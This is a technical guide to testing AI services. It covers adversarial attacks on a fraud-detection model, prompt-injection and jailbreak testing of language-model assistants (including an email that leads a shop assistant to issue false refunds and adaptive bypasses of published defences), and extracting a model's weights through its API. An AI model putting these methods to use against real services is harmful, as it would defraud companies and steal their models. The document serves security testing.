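A tester who sees only the model's scores can search for adversarial inputs at random. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by adding vertical stripes to a picture, as strong as the limit on pixel changes allows. It then repeatedly picks a square at random, shifts its colours and sends the new picture to the model. It keeps the change only if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label shrinks. The squares get smaller over time, and the search stops when the model returns a wrong label.

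A transaction has no neighbouring pixels, so the equivalent attack changes a few fields at random and keeps any change that lowers the fraud score. Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack against tree models but applied the rules only after the search, the treatment that left 3.7 successes on the loans. A company with a tree model should build the rules into the search, which is easy because the search only has to propose valid payments.

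*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for endpoints that return only a decision, with no score to guide the search. The attack starts from an input that already gets the answer the attacker wants, however different it is from the original, and moves towards the original. Each round tries a small random step sideways, at the same distance from the original, and then a small step closer. The attack keeps the move if the input still gets that answer. It adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them succeed.

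A thief who wants to make a 900-euro payment could start from any payment the model approves and change it bit by bit towards the 900-euro one. With an API account, the thief can submit impossible payments along the way, and only the last one has to be feasible. On standard image models, the Boundary Attack produced pictures about as close to the originals as the best gradient-based attacks did. Brendel and colleagues also ran it against two of Clarifai's commercial models, which recognise brands and celebrities.

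Some attackers need very few queries to the endpoint. They use gradients to craft an adversarial example against a substitute model that does the same job, then send only the finished example to the real endpoint. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. ETSI suggests that these shared mistakes arise partly from features of the data that help with prediction but are easily disrupted by small changes to the input.

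The fraud company is more exposed to transfer attacks than most because it started from an openly available model. An attacker who guesses which model it was can download it. Otherwise, the attacker has to train a substitute, which is getting easier. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes training substitutes for image classifiers on pictures from commercial image generators, with few queries to the target and no private data.

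### How many queries it takes

The early attacks needed many queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 per image, and on ImageNet photographs their attack used on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier score-based attack. Decision-only attacks needed even more queries, and the Boundary Attack was especially inefficient because it moves at random.

Attacks have improved quickly since then. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several decision-only attacks against the same image model in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, using 200 pictures and allowing each value to change by at most 5% of its range. The table gives the attack success rate within each query budget.

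| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (2020) | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS (2020) | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 100% |
| ADBA, the strongest earlier attack | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues ran the competing attacks themselves, and the older ones might do better with more careful settings. Still, a tester using RayS with 100 queries would have found that the model withstood 75% of attacks, while a newer attack with the same number of queries fooled the model on two thirds of the images. At 5,000 queries, the results of three of the four attacks look identical.

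Liu and colleagues then attacked four commercial image-labelling services. They succeeded on 100% of pictures with Imagga and Google, 90% with Baidu and 75% with Tencent, and the median successful attack took 21 to 23 queries. ADBA succeeded on between 33% and 83%. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a successful transfer attack on Baidu using 60 pictures prepared on a freely available model, with a success rate at least 5% higher than earlier transfer methods.

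I don't expect these numbers to carry over directly to a fraud model. The attack counted as successful if the service gave any wrong label, whereas a thief needs one particular answer. The new attack is also fast partly because it starts from patterns typical of photographs, which transactions lack. But a picture has about 150,000 values and a payment may have a few dozen, so the attacker has much less to search through.

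Attacking a live service also raises a legal problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such probing may breach the providers' terms of service. They paid for their accounts and kept the request rate low. A laboratory testing a customer's endpoint can get the customer's written permission, and should also ask the cloud host.

An attack that succeeds on the model may still fail at the endpoint, because other software processes the input first. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tried several score-based attacks on a local model that stood in for a remote one. Square Attack was among the fastest but failed on 13 of 150 pictures. Only about 15% of its examples still worked after JPEG compression, which many websites apply to every upload. For payments, rounding or currency conversion could have a similar effect. The laboratory should test the model directly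 and then resend the successful examples through the gateway.

### When a weak attack makes a model look safe

If an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack was bad. Testers often can't tell which, and Brendel and colleagues blame this for premature claims that particular models were robust.

The best-known cause is gradient masking, where something hides the gradient without moving the boundary between right and wrong answers. For example, if the fraud company rounds its internal scores to whole numbers, the score changes in steps and the gradient on each step is zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow and finds no adversarial inputs. The payments that would fool the model still exist, and a decision-only attack can find them.

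Decision trees have this shape from the start. Zeng and colleagues also ran their gradient attack on tree models, but treated the results as blanks, where a less careful tester could have reported perfect robustness.

Their benchmark also has a more surprising result, measured in PR-AUC, which describes how well a model's scores rank fraud above honest payments. A perfect model gets 1, and a useless one gets roughly the share of fraud in the data. On a set of card payments with 0.17% fraud, a tree model still had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack, but under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, it had 0.002, about what random scores would get. HopSkipJump looks for the smallest change that works and does not keep to a fixed limit, so the comparison may not be entirely fair. I would still not want to publish the 0.774 alone.

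Some simple checks catch many bad attacks:

- An attack that uses the full model should do at least as well as one that sees only decisions. If it does worse, something is probably masking the gradient.
- Success should rise when the tester allows larger changes.
- If the tester allows any change at all, success should reach nearly 100%.

Defences make the problem worse, because a defence may stop only the attack that its inventor tried. Defensive distillation, a way of training networks to resist adversarial examples, looked effective until Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that beat it. Two papers in the reference list of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) suggest that this was common. In one, from 2017, the same two researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. The other, from 2018, is called "Obfuscated Gradients Give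 a False Sense of Security".

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concluded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that anyone who proposes a defence should test it against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. Researchers now generally expect this. In 2020, Croce and Hein added AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no manual tuning. One is a self-adjusting form of projected gradient descent. Another, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it can test a model that only hides them. AutoAttack is a good minimum test for image models, but it can't replace an adaptive attack because it is the same for every defence. Its limits on how far an input can be changed also don't fit payments.

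Suppose the fraud company defends its classifier by adding a small random amount to every score. Square Attack compares scores that are nearly equal, so the noise will make some comparisons wrong and lower its success rate. An adaptive attacker can send each payment ten times and average the scores, or use only the decisions. The noise increases the number of queries the attack needs but doesn't change which payments get through.

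The same caution applies to adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, it was the best defence for neural networks on the three datasets that had rules. On the loans, it raised PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, roughly the undefended model's score with no attack. But the training and test attacks came from the same family, so an attacker with a different method might do better. Clipping extreme values before scoring, a typical input check, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse.

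### A worked test of the fraud-detection API

All the numbers in this example are invented. The company has 1,250 past payments, drawn at random, that investigators confirmed as fraud. The model catches 1,000 of them and misses 250. The laboratory attacks only the 1,000, because a payment the model already misses can't show whether an adversarial change would fool it.

The company and the laboratory agree in advance on the feasible changes in the table above and set a threshold of 5% for the share of payments that may get through. Under the decision rule in the previous section, the result is PASS if up to 38 of 1,000 payments get through, FAIL if 63 or more do, and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise.

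They also agree on two query budgets per payment. A budget of 50 represents a thief at shop checkouts with a supply of stolen cards, and a budget of 1,000 represents a thief who has registered as a shop and has an API key. The laboratory also tries other budgets to see how the results change with the number of queries.

| Payments that got through, out of 1,000 | 10 queries | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
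|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a substitute (one query) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Score-based random search | 6 | 24 | 41 | 214 | 262 |
| Decision-based attack | 1 | 7 | 19 | 171 | 255 |
| At least one attack succeeded | 18 | 34 | 52 | 231 | 284 |

The verdict is PASS at 50 queries, with 34 successful attacks, and FAIL at 1,000 queries, with 231. At 100 queries, it would be INCONCLUSIVE. The laboratory uses the bottom row, which is slightly strict on the company because it assumes that the attacker always picks the right method.

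If the laboratory plots the bottom row with the budgets on a logarithmic scale, the curve starts close to zero, climbs most steeply between 100 and 1,000 queries and then flattens. The flat part is hard to interpret because the 716 payments that survived 5,000 queries may be safe under the agreed rules, or the attacks may be too weak. The laboratory can learn more by letting the search change every field, including account age. If many payments still survive, it should suspect that the search is too weak.

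The PASS matters only if something limits a thief to 50 queries. At the 60 requests a minute assumed earlier, a thief with an API account can send 1,000 queries in about 17 minutes. The company could lower the rate limit, return a decision instead of a score, or retrain the model. In this example, hiding the score would not be enough on its own, because the decision-based attack still gets 171 payments through at 1,000 queries, which is also a FAIL.

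The company should also count the 250 frauds. Adding them to the 231 gives 481 of 1,250 confirmed frauds, so a patient thief would get about 38% of this fraud past the model.

The test takes more than seven million queries, because every payment that survives uses its full 5,000 with each of the two search methods. Through one key at 60 requests a minute, that would take nearly three months, so the laboratory needs a copy of the service without the rate limit.

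### What metamorphic tests and fuzzing add

Unlike the attacks above, metamorphic tests don't need confirmed frauds to start from, because they only compare outputs. For example, the fraud model should give nearly the same score to a payment in euros and to the same payment in dollars, and exactly the same score to "499.5" and "499.50". If the scores for the two currencies differ much, a thief may be able to get a lower score just by choosing the currency. ETSI warns that such relations between inputs and outputs are usually specific to the domain and can be hard to find, so someone who knows payments should write them.

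Ordinary fuzzing is good at finding mistakes in the software around the model. A fuzzer might send negative amounts, merchant codes that don't exist and requests with missing fields. Missing fields deserve special attention because many systems fill them with typical values, as Zeng and colleagues do when they prepare their data. If the fraud API does this too, anyone who can leave out an incriminating field gets a typical value in its place. This attack takes one query and no search, and the methods above would miss it because they only change values that are already there.

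Random changes also provide a useful baseline. Suppose the laboratory makes 50 random feasible changes to each of the 1,000 payments and 30 payments get through. The attacks got 34 through with the same number of attempts, so they would have added almost nothing, and the laboratory should improve them before relying on the PASS.

ETSI argues that it makes sense to build a database of adversarial examples because they transfer between models. The fraud company can keep the 284 payments that got through and replay them against each new version of the model, which takes 284 queries. A new version that blocks all of them may have new weak spots, so the replay can't replace the full search.

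## How is a language model behind an API tested against adversarial prompts?

The fraud-detection company can list the changes a thief could make to a payment, but the LLM platform can't do the same for prompts because its attackers can type anything. A distance limit doesn't help, because adding "not" to a sentence changes only one word but reverses the meaning, and two prompts with no words in common can mean the same thing. An attacker also has no reason to stay close to an original text.

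Testers therefore leave the input unrestricted and look at what the model does with it. There is no single correct answer to compare with, so NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, a post on the security company's blog, recommends checking that the model's behaviour stays within set bounds. This requires a list of forbidden outcomes, a set of attack cases, and a judge (a person, a program or another model) to decide whether a forbidden outcome occurred.

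A forbidden outcome should be specific enough for two people to agree on whether it happened, such as "issues a refund for goods that nobody returned" rather than "gives harmful advice". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, each of which supposedly asked for something that AI companies' usage policies forbid. It classifies the ten prompts about political activities as one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two harmless questions. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the prompts, had reported an attack success rate above 80% in that category, but this is weak evidence of a safety problem if most of the answers were acceptable.

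An attack case combines one forbidden outcome with one setting: the operator's instructions, the user's task, the tools the model can use, and the place where the attacker can put text. The tester then tries many texts there.

### Direct and indirect attacks

In a direct attack, the attacker types the prompt. Researchers often call this a jailbreak if the aim is to get content that the provider forbids. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the model will read on another person's behalf, such as an email or a web page. For example, someone could email a shop hidden instructions to issue a refund, which the shop's virtual assistant would read when an employee asks it to summarise the inbox.

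Both kinds reach the endpoint in the same form. The assistant sends the shop's instructions, the employee's question and the email together. As NVISO explains, the model processes them as a single stream of tokens with no separation of privilege. It can't reliably tell which parts to trust.

A direct attacker needs an account, which the provider can slow down or close. An indirect attacker doesn't, because honest customers send the requests that carry the attack. The number of indirect attempts depends on how many assistants read the attacker's text, so a tester shouldn't base the query budget for these attacks on the rate limit.

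Indirect attacks also seem to work more often. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. Part of the gap may come from the scenarios, which presumably differed between the two kinds of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported a similar pattern for GPT-5.6, with low failure rates for attacks in the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content.

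A laboratory that tests only the chat box will therefore probably get too favourable a result. The wired-gov notice on EN 304 223 lists indirect prompt injection among the threats the standard addresses. The provider can test its model with simulated tools, but only the shop knows what its assistant can read and do, so the shop has to test the complete assistant.

### A public competition on agents

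An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending an email or editing a file. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize fund. Its co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition, and from the British and American government AI security institutes.

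The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use software tools, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each, the participant controlled one piece of text, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file, and everything else was fixed. The text had to make the model carry out a specified harmful action. In most scenarios the model's final answer also had to show no sign of the action, since users tend to read only that answer. The organisers gave the 13 models random names that differed between participants, to stop people from concentrating on one well-known model.

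The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. Attempts succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). They succeeded more often against tool-using agents (4.8%) than against agents that operate a computer (3.1%) or write code (2.5%).

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester with a small budget should therefore collect attacks that have beaten strong models. Many attacks failed when replayed, even on the model they had originally beaten.

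Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers rarely have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so the participants had not run out of ideas and a better attacker could presumably have exceeded 0.5%. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and it is unclear how much difference that made.

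### Per attempt or per case

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches their goal. The two rates can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts, but participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. Judging whether an attacker will eventually succeed, for example in getting a refund, requires the second rate.

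The success rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants saw the agent's response before choosing whether to submit it to the judges, and they submitted 67,634 responses. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report the 3.2% rate, which counts any success that nobody submitted as a failure. The 2025 competition's success rate is similarly ambiguous. The competition had about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, but its reported overall rate is 12.7%, which must use a different denominator or be an average.

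These choices can determine which of two attacks looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. The older method got one response per prompt, while the new one got 392 and counted as successful if the most promising of them was harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition alone by sending another set of harmful prompts to Llama 2, with no attack added, and sampling 50 responses to each at a very random setting. At least one response was judged harmful for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 attack methods in Chu and colleagues' study reached 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough because the judges weren't identical, but a tester who reports success over many attempts should include plain repetition as a baseline.

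### What a hundred attempts add

By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it fails when that chance varies between cases. Suppose an assistant has 100 weak points and each attempt on any of them succeeds 1% of the time. After 100 attempts on each, the attacker will have broken about 63. If instead one weak point always fails and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but the attacker breaks only one, however long the attack continues.

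Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they made Llama 2's answers more random. The average chance of success per response barely changed except at the most random settings. But some prompts that had almost never worked now worked occasionally, and the success rate over 49 responses rose.

System cards, the documents in which AI companies describe how they tested a new model, now sometimes give results for several different numbers of attempts. The table compares some of these results with the formula. The figures for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from a chart that Schneier (2026) discussed in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, after Anthropic released Opus 5 in July. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat.

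| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier set of strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |

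The measured rate is below the formula's estimate in every row, so some cases are probably much harder than others. The formula can also be too low, because an attacker who revises the prompt after each failure may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. The only safe approach is to run as many attempts as the attacker could make.

The figures also depend on which parts of the system the tester includes. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 fell to 57.1%. In a separate browser-agent test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. Opus 4.5 failed against 8.0% of attacks with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with new ones. Anthropic had added the new safeguards around its own browser extension, so a developer building a browser agent on the API should check whether they apply there too.

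Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, this result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 2.3% in similar scenarios. Although 6,000 attempts failed in a public challenge, the software developer Willison (2026) would not deploy a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

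Buyers can't yet compare providers by their system cards. In VentureBeat's comparison, which predates Opus 5, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave results for four kinds of use and several numbers of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on one kind of use, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. A buyer choosing a platform should ask how many attempts are behind any figure, or run the same test on each candidate.

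### Errors by the judge

A competition with 270,000 attempts can't have people read every answer, so testers usually leave the judging to a model. If the judge correctly flags a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, and the true success rate is a, the tester will on average report

t × a + f × (1 − a)

A judge's overall accuracy is not enough to make two systems comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The tester reports a success rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This can happen if the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones on the first system, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second.

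False alarms distort the results most for models that resist most attacks. If the true attack success rate is 1%, and the judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, the reported rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the reported successes are false alarms. A tester who knows the judge's detection rate t and false alarm rate f can correct for this by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing by t − f.

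Repeated attempts make the problem worse. With a 2% false-alarm rate, a judge that reads 100 harmless answers has an 87% chance of flagging at least one. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack called Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered versions of a prompt, looked like the strongest method but had the lowest success rate once the researchers corrected for wrongly flagged answers.

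Judges also miss successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (2026) compared a classifier trained for the task with three general language models instructed to grade answers. The classifier found 97% of the real successes, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. The general models wrongly flagged few answers but found only between 6% and 65% of the successes. Two testers using different general models might therefore report 6 and 65 successes for the same 100 successful attacks.

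The study recommends checking the judge against a human-labelled sample and correcting the success rate for wrong flags. The rate also needs correcting for any successes the judge misses. If a judge flags 5% of answers, 90% of its flags are right and it finds half the successes, the true rate is 5% × 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 9%. The labelled sample should come from the endpoint under test and include answers that the judge did not flag.

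Testers can often avoid the problem by choosing outcomes that a program can check. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in the 2026 competition, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In most of them, a language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10, with a pass mark that the organisers had not tuned on their own data. For the shop's assistant, a script can look in the order database for refunds that shouldn't be there. It is much harder for a program to check whether an answer contains dangerous advice, so people should probably read at least the answers that decide the verdict.

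### What happened when researchers attacked the defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack that wasn't adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence. They used four methods: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns to write better attacks from feedback on earlier ones), an evolutionary search that keeps and alters the most promising texts, and an online competition with more than 500 people. Against most defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. The table shows five of the defences.

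| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a second model to flag injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless task and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

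On the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, the first two defences had let through as few as 1% of attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every case.

It is less clear what this means for an endpoint that limits requests. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. In the tests against filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which a provider would normally hide. On a live endpoint, the attacker might see only a refusal and run out of requests before finding an attack that works.

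The laboratory can run the test twice, once giving the attacker the feedback and query budget of a real customer and once giving full knowledge of the defence. If the endpoint survives only the first run, it depends on its rate limit and on secrecy, and the laboratory should report this. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses an intermediate setting, with up to ten rounds of queries, and refines its attacks separately for each defence. It describes adaptive testing of web agent defences as still limited in scope.

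### Checklists, automated tools and what they miss

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. ETSI's guide to the AI standard cites both that list and Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's open-source testing framework. In the conceptual test of provision 5.2.2-2, the laboratory can use the list to check whether the provider has overlooked a common kind of attack, but the list doesn't set a pass mark.

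OWASP's *AI Exchange* describes several free tools for testing generative models, including PyRIT, Garak and Promptfoo. Such tools typically send a large collection of prompts to the endpoint, pass each answer to a judge and count the successful attacks. A provider can run one overnight after every update, and a jump in the attack success rate is a good reason to stop a release.

A low score means much less, because the model or its filter may have been trained on the same public prompts. NVISO describes a team that added known attacks to its test suite and launched a chatbot with apparently good coverage. Within two days, a user got round the chatbot's one rule with a simple variation missing from the suite. Dziemian and colleagues kept most of their successful attacks private, apparently in part so that developers could not train on them, and plan to run new competitions every quarter.

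A suite that sends each prompt once also misses attacks that develop over a conversation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on Cisco's tests of 15 models, which compared single prompts with longer exchanges. Cisco suggested that buyers examine by hand any model whose attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between the two, and eight of the 15 models exceeded that gap. Fixed suites also rarely include the shop's own tools, so they can't test whether an email can trigger a refund.

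### Refusals of harmless requests

An attack success rate means little without the rate at which the endpoint refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, reports that the model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones.

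Attacks are rare, so a filter with a small error rate can still block many honest requests. Suppose an LLM platform handles a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. A filter that stops 90 of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests will block about 10,000 honest requests, or 111 for every attack it stops. A stricter filter would probably make this worse. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the texts that got past the filters looked like ordinary business messages, and that the filters already flagged more harmless data than other defences did.

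The laboratory should measure refusals on two sets of harmless requests. The first is a sample of ordinary use. The second contains requests that resemble attacks, such as an employee asking for a translation of a suspicious email, or a teacher who wants to explain phishing to a class. Refusals in the second set show how the defence affects the customers it is most likely to block by mistake. The provider and the laboratory should agree on a refusal limit for both sets before testing, since otherwise the provider can pass the attack test with a model that also refuses many harmless requests.

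### A worked test of the shop's assistant

The numbers in this example are invented. A shop's assistant reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. The laboratory writes 60 attack cases, each with a forbidden outcome that a script can detect, and makes 100 attempts per case. After each failed attempt, the testers may revise the text using only what a real attacker could see. The shop is deciding whether to buy a filter, so the laboratory runs the whole test twice, with and without the filter.

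| Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of 6,000 | 240 (4%) | 90 (1.5%) |
| Cases with at least one success, out of 60 | 33 (55%) | 21 (35%) |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 1,000 | 8 | 31 |

The filter protects only 12 of the 33 cases, although its seller could truthfully say that it stops more than 60% of successful attacks. With the filter, the assistant also refuses nearly four times as many honest customers. If the shop had required that attackers break no more than 10% of cases within 100 attempts, the assistant would fail with or without the filter.

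At a success rate of 1.5% per attempt, the formula predicts that 78% of cases would break within 100 attempts, but only 35% did. The successes must therefore cluster in certain cases, and the laboratory should look at those first. If most of them involve refunds, the shop could require an employee to approve each refund, which would help even when an attack on the model succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such restrictions on what an agent can do because the same attacks worked on so many models.

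After the change, the laboratory repeats the test with both old and new attacks. Even if none of the 6,000 attempts succeeds, they cover only 60 cases, so by the rule of three, up to about 5% of similar cases could still be vulnerable.

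## How is it tested whether customers can copy the model?

Model extraction works just as well when the endpoint answers every query correctly, so a tester who looks only for the wrong or forbidden answers produced by adversarial examples and hostile prompts will miss it. To measure the risk, the tester has to build a copy of the model with a limited number of queries and check how good the copy is.

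### Three kinds of copy

The most ambitious attackers want the model's exact parameters. Others will settle for a functionally equal copy, which gives the same output as the original for every input even if its parameters differ. A competitor may need only a copy that does the job about as well as the original and costs much less to develop.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) divides extraction attacks by whether they aim for accuracy or fidelity. Task accuracy is the share of tasks the copy gets right, so it measures whether the copy could compete. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same output as the original, right or wrong, so it measures how close the copy is to functional equivalence. Neither shows whether an attacker has the exact parameters, which the developer can check by comparing the recovered numbers with the real ones.

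A copy can be as accurate as the original model and still have lower fidelity. Suppose the fraud model classifies 900 of 1,000 payments correctly, and a copy also gets 900 right but shares only 40 of the original's 100 mistakes. Both are 90% accurate, but they disagree on 120 payments, so the copy's fidelity is 88%. This copy would satisfy a competitor. It is less useful to a thief who wants to know exactly which payments the real model approves, although adversarial examples developed on a rough copy often work on the original too.

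A useless copy can also have high fidelity. If the fraud model flags five payments in every thousand, a program that approves everything agrees with it 99.5% of the time. The tester should report fidelity separately for the payments that the original flags.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured how often copies agreed with the original models, both on inputs resembling the model's ordinary data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs. One copy of a small neural network agreed with the original on 98.2% of the ordinary inputs and 94.3% of the uniform ones. A thief looking for loopholes probably cares more about unusual inputs, so a test of the fraud API should include both ordinary and uniform inputs.

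### A fraud scorer with three features

Logistic regression is one of the simplest and most widely used classifiers. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the fraud company uses one with three features, all of which the customer fills in: the amount in hundreds of euros, the number of payments in the past hour, and whether the card is foreign (1) or not (0). The score is

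score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w1 × amount + w2 × recent payments + w3 × foreign + b

An attacker who receives the score can reverse the last step, because

ln(score / (1 − score)) = z

The left side is the log-odds, which the attacker can calculate from the API's answer. The right side is a linear expression with four unknowns, the three weights and the constant b. Four suitable payments give four equations, enough to solve for all four unknowns. The payments and weights below are invented.

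| Payment | Amount | Recent payments | Foreign card | Score returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100 | 0 | No | 0.069138 | −2.6 |
| B | €600 | 0 | No | 0.354344 | −0.6 |
| C | €100 | 2 | No | 0.231475 | −1.2 |
| D | €100 | 0 | Yes | 0.182426 | −1.5 |

B differs from A only by €500, and its log-odds are 2.0 higher, so w1 is 2.0 ÷ 5, or 0.4. C has two more recent payments than A and log-odds 1.4 higher, so w2 is 0.7. D differs from A only in the foreign card, so w3 is the difference in their log-odds, 1.1. Substituting these weights into the equation for A gives b = −2.6 − 0.4 = −3.0. The attacker now has the exact model, and the four queries took four seconds at 60 requests a minute.

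Copying a logistic regression with d features generally takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied models trained on several public datasets this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion.

The researchers also attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service. Amazon transformed the inputs before scoring them and only partly documented how. The researchers worked out the transformation by changing one input at a time and observing where the score changed. Copying a model that predicted income took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and 15 cents, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

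The fraud company's real model is probably more complicated than logistic regression, but this may not protect it, because the company started from an openly available model. If it trained only a new final layer, an attacker who has downloaded the same open model can compute everything up to that layer locally and only has to extract a logistic regression. With 768 features going into the final layer, this would take 769 queries, or about 13 minutes at 60 requests a minute. Carlini and colleagues describe a 2021 attack on language models that worked in a similar way.

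### What rounding and risk bands change

An obvious defence is to return the score with fewer decimals, which makes the attacker's equations slightly wrong. The table shows the effect on the example.

| Parameter | True value | Recovered from two decimals | Recovered from one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (amount) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| w2 (recent payments) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| w3 (foreign card) | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.81 |
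| b (constant) | −3.00 | −2.98 | −2.56 |

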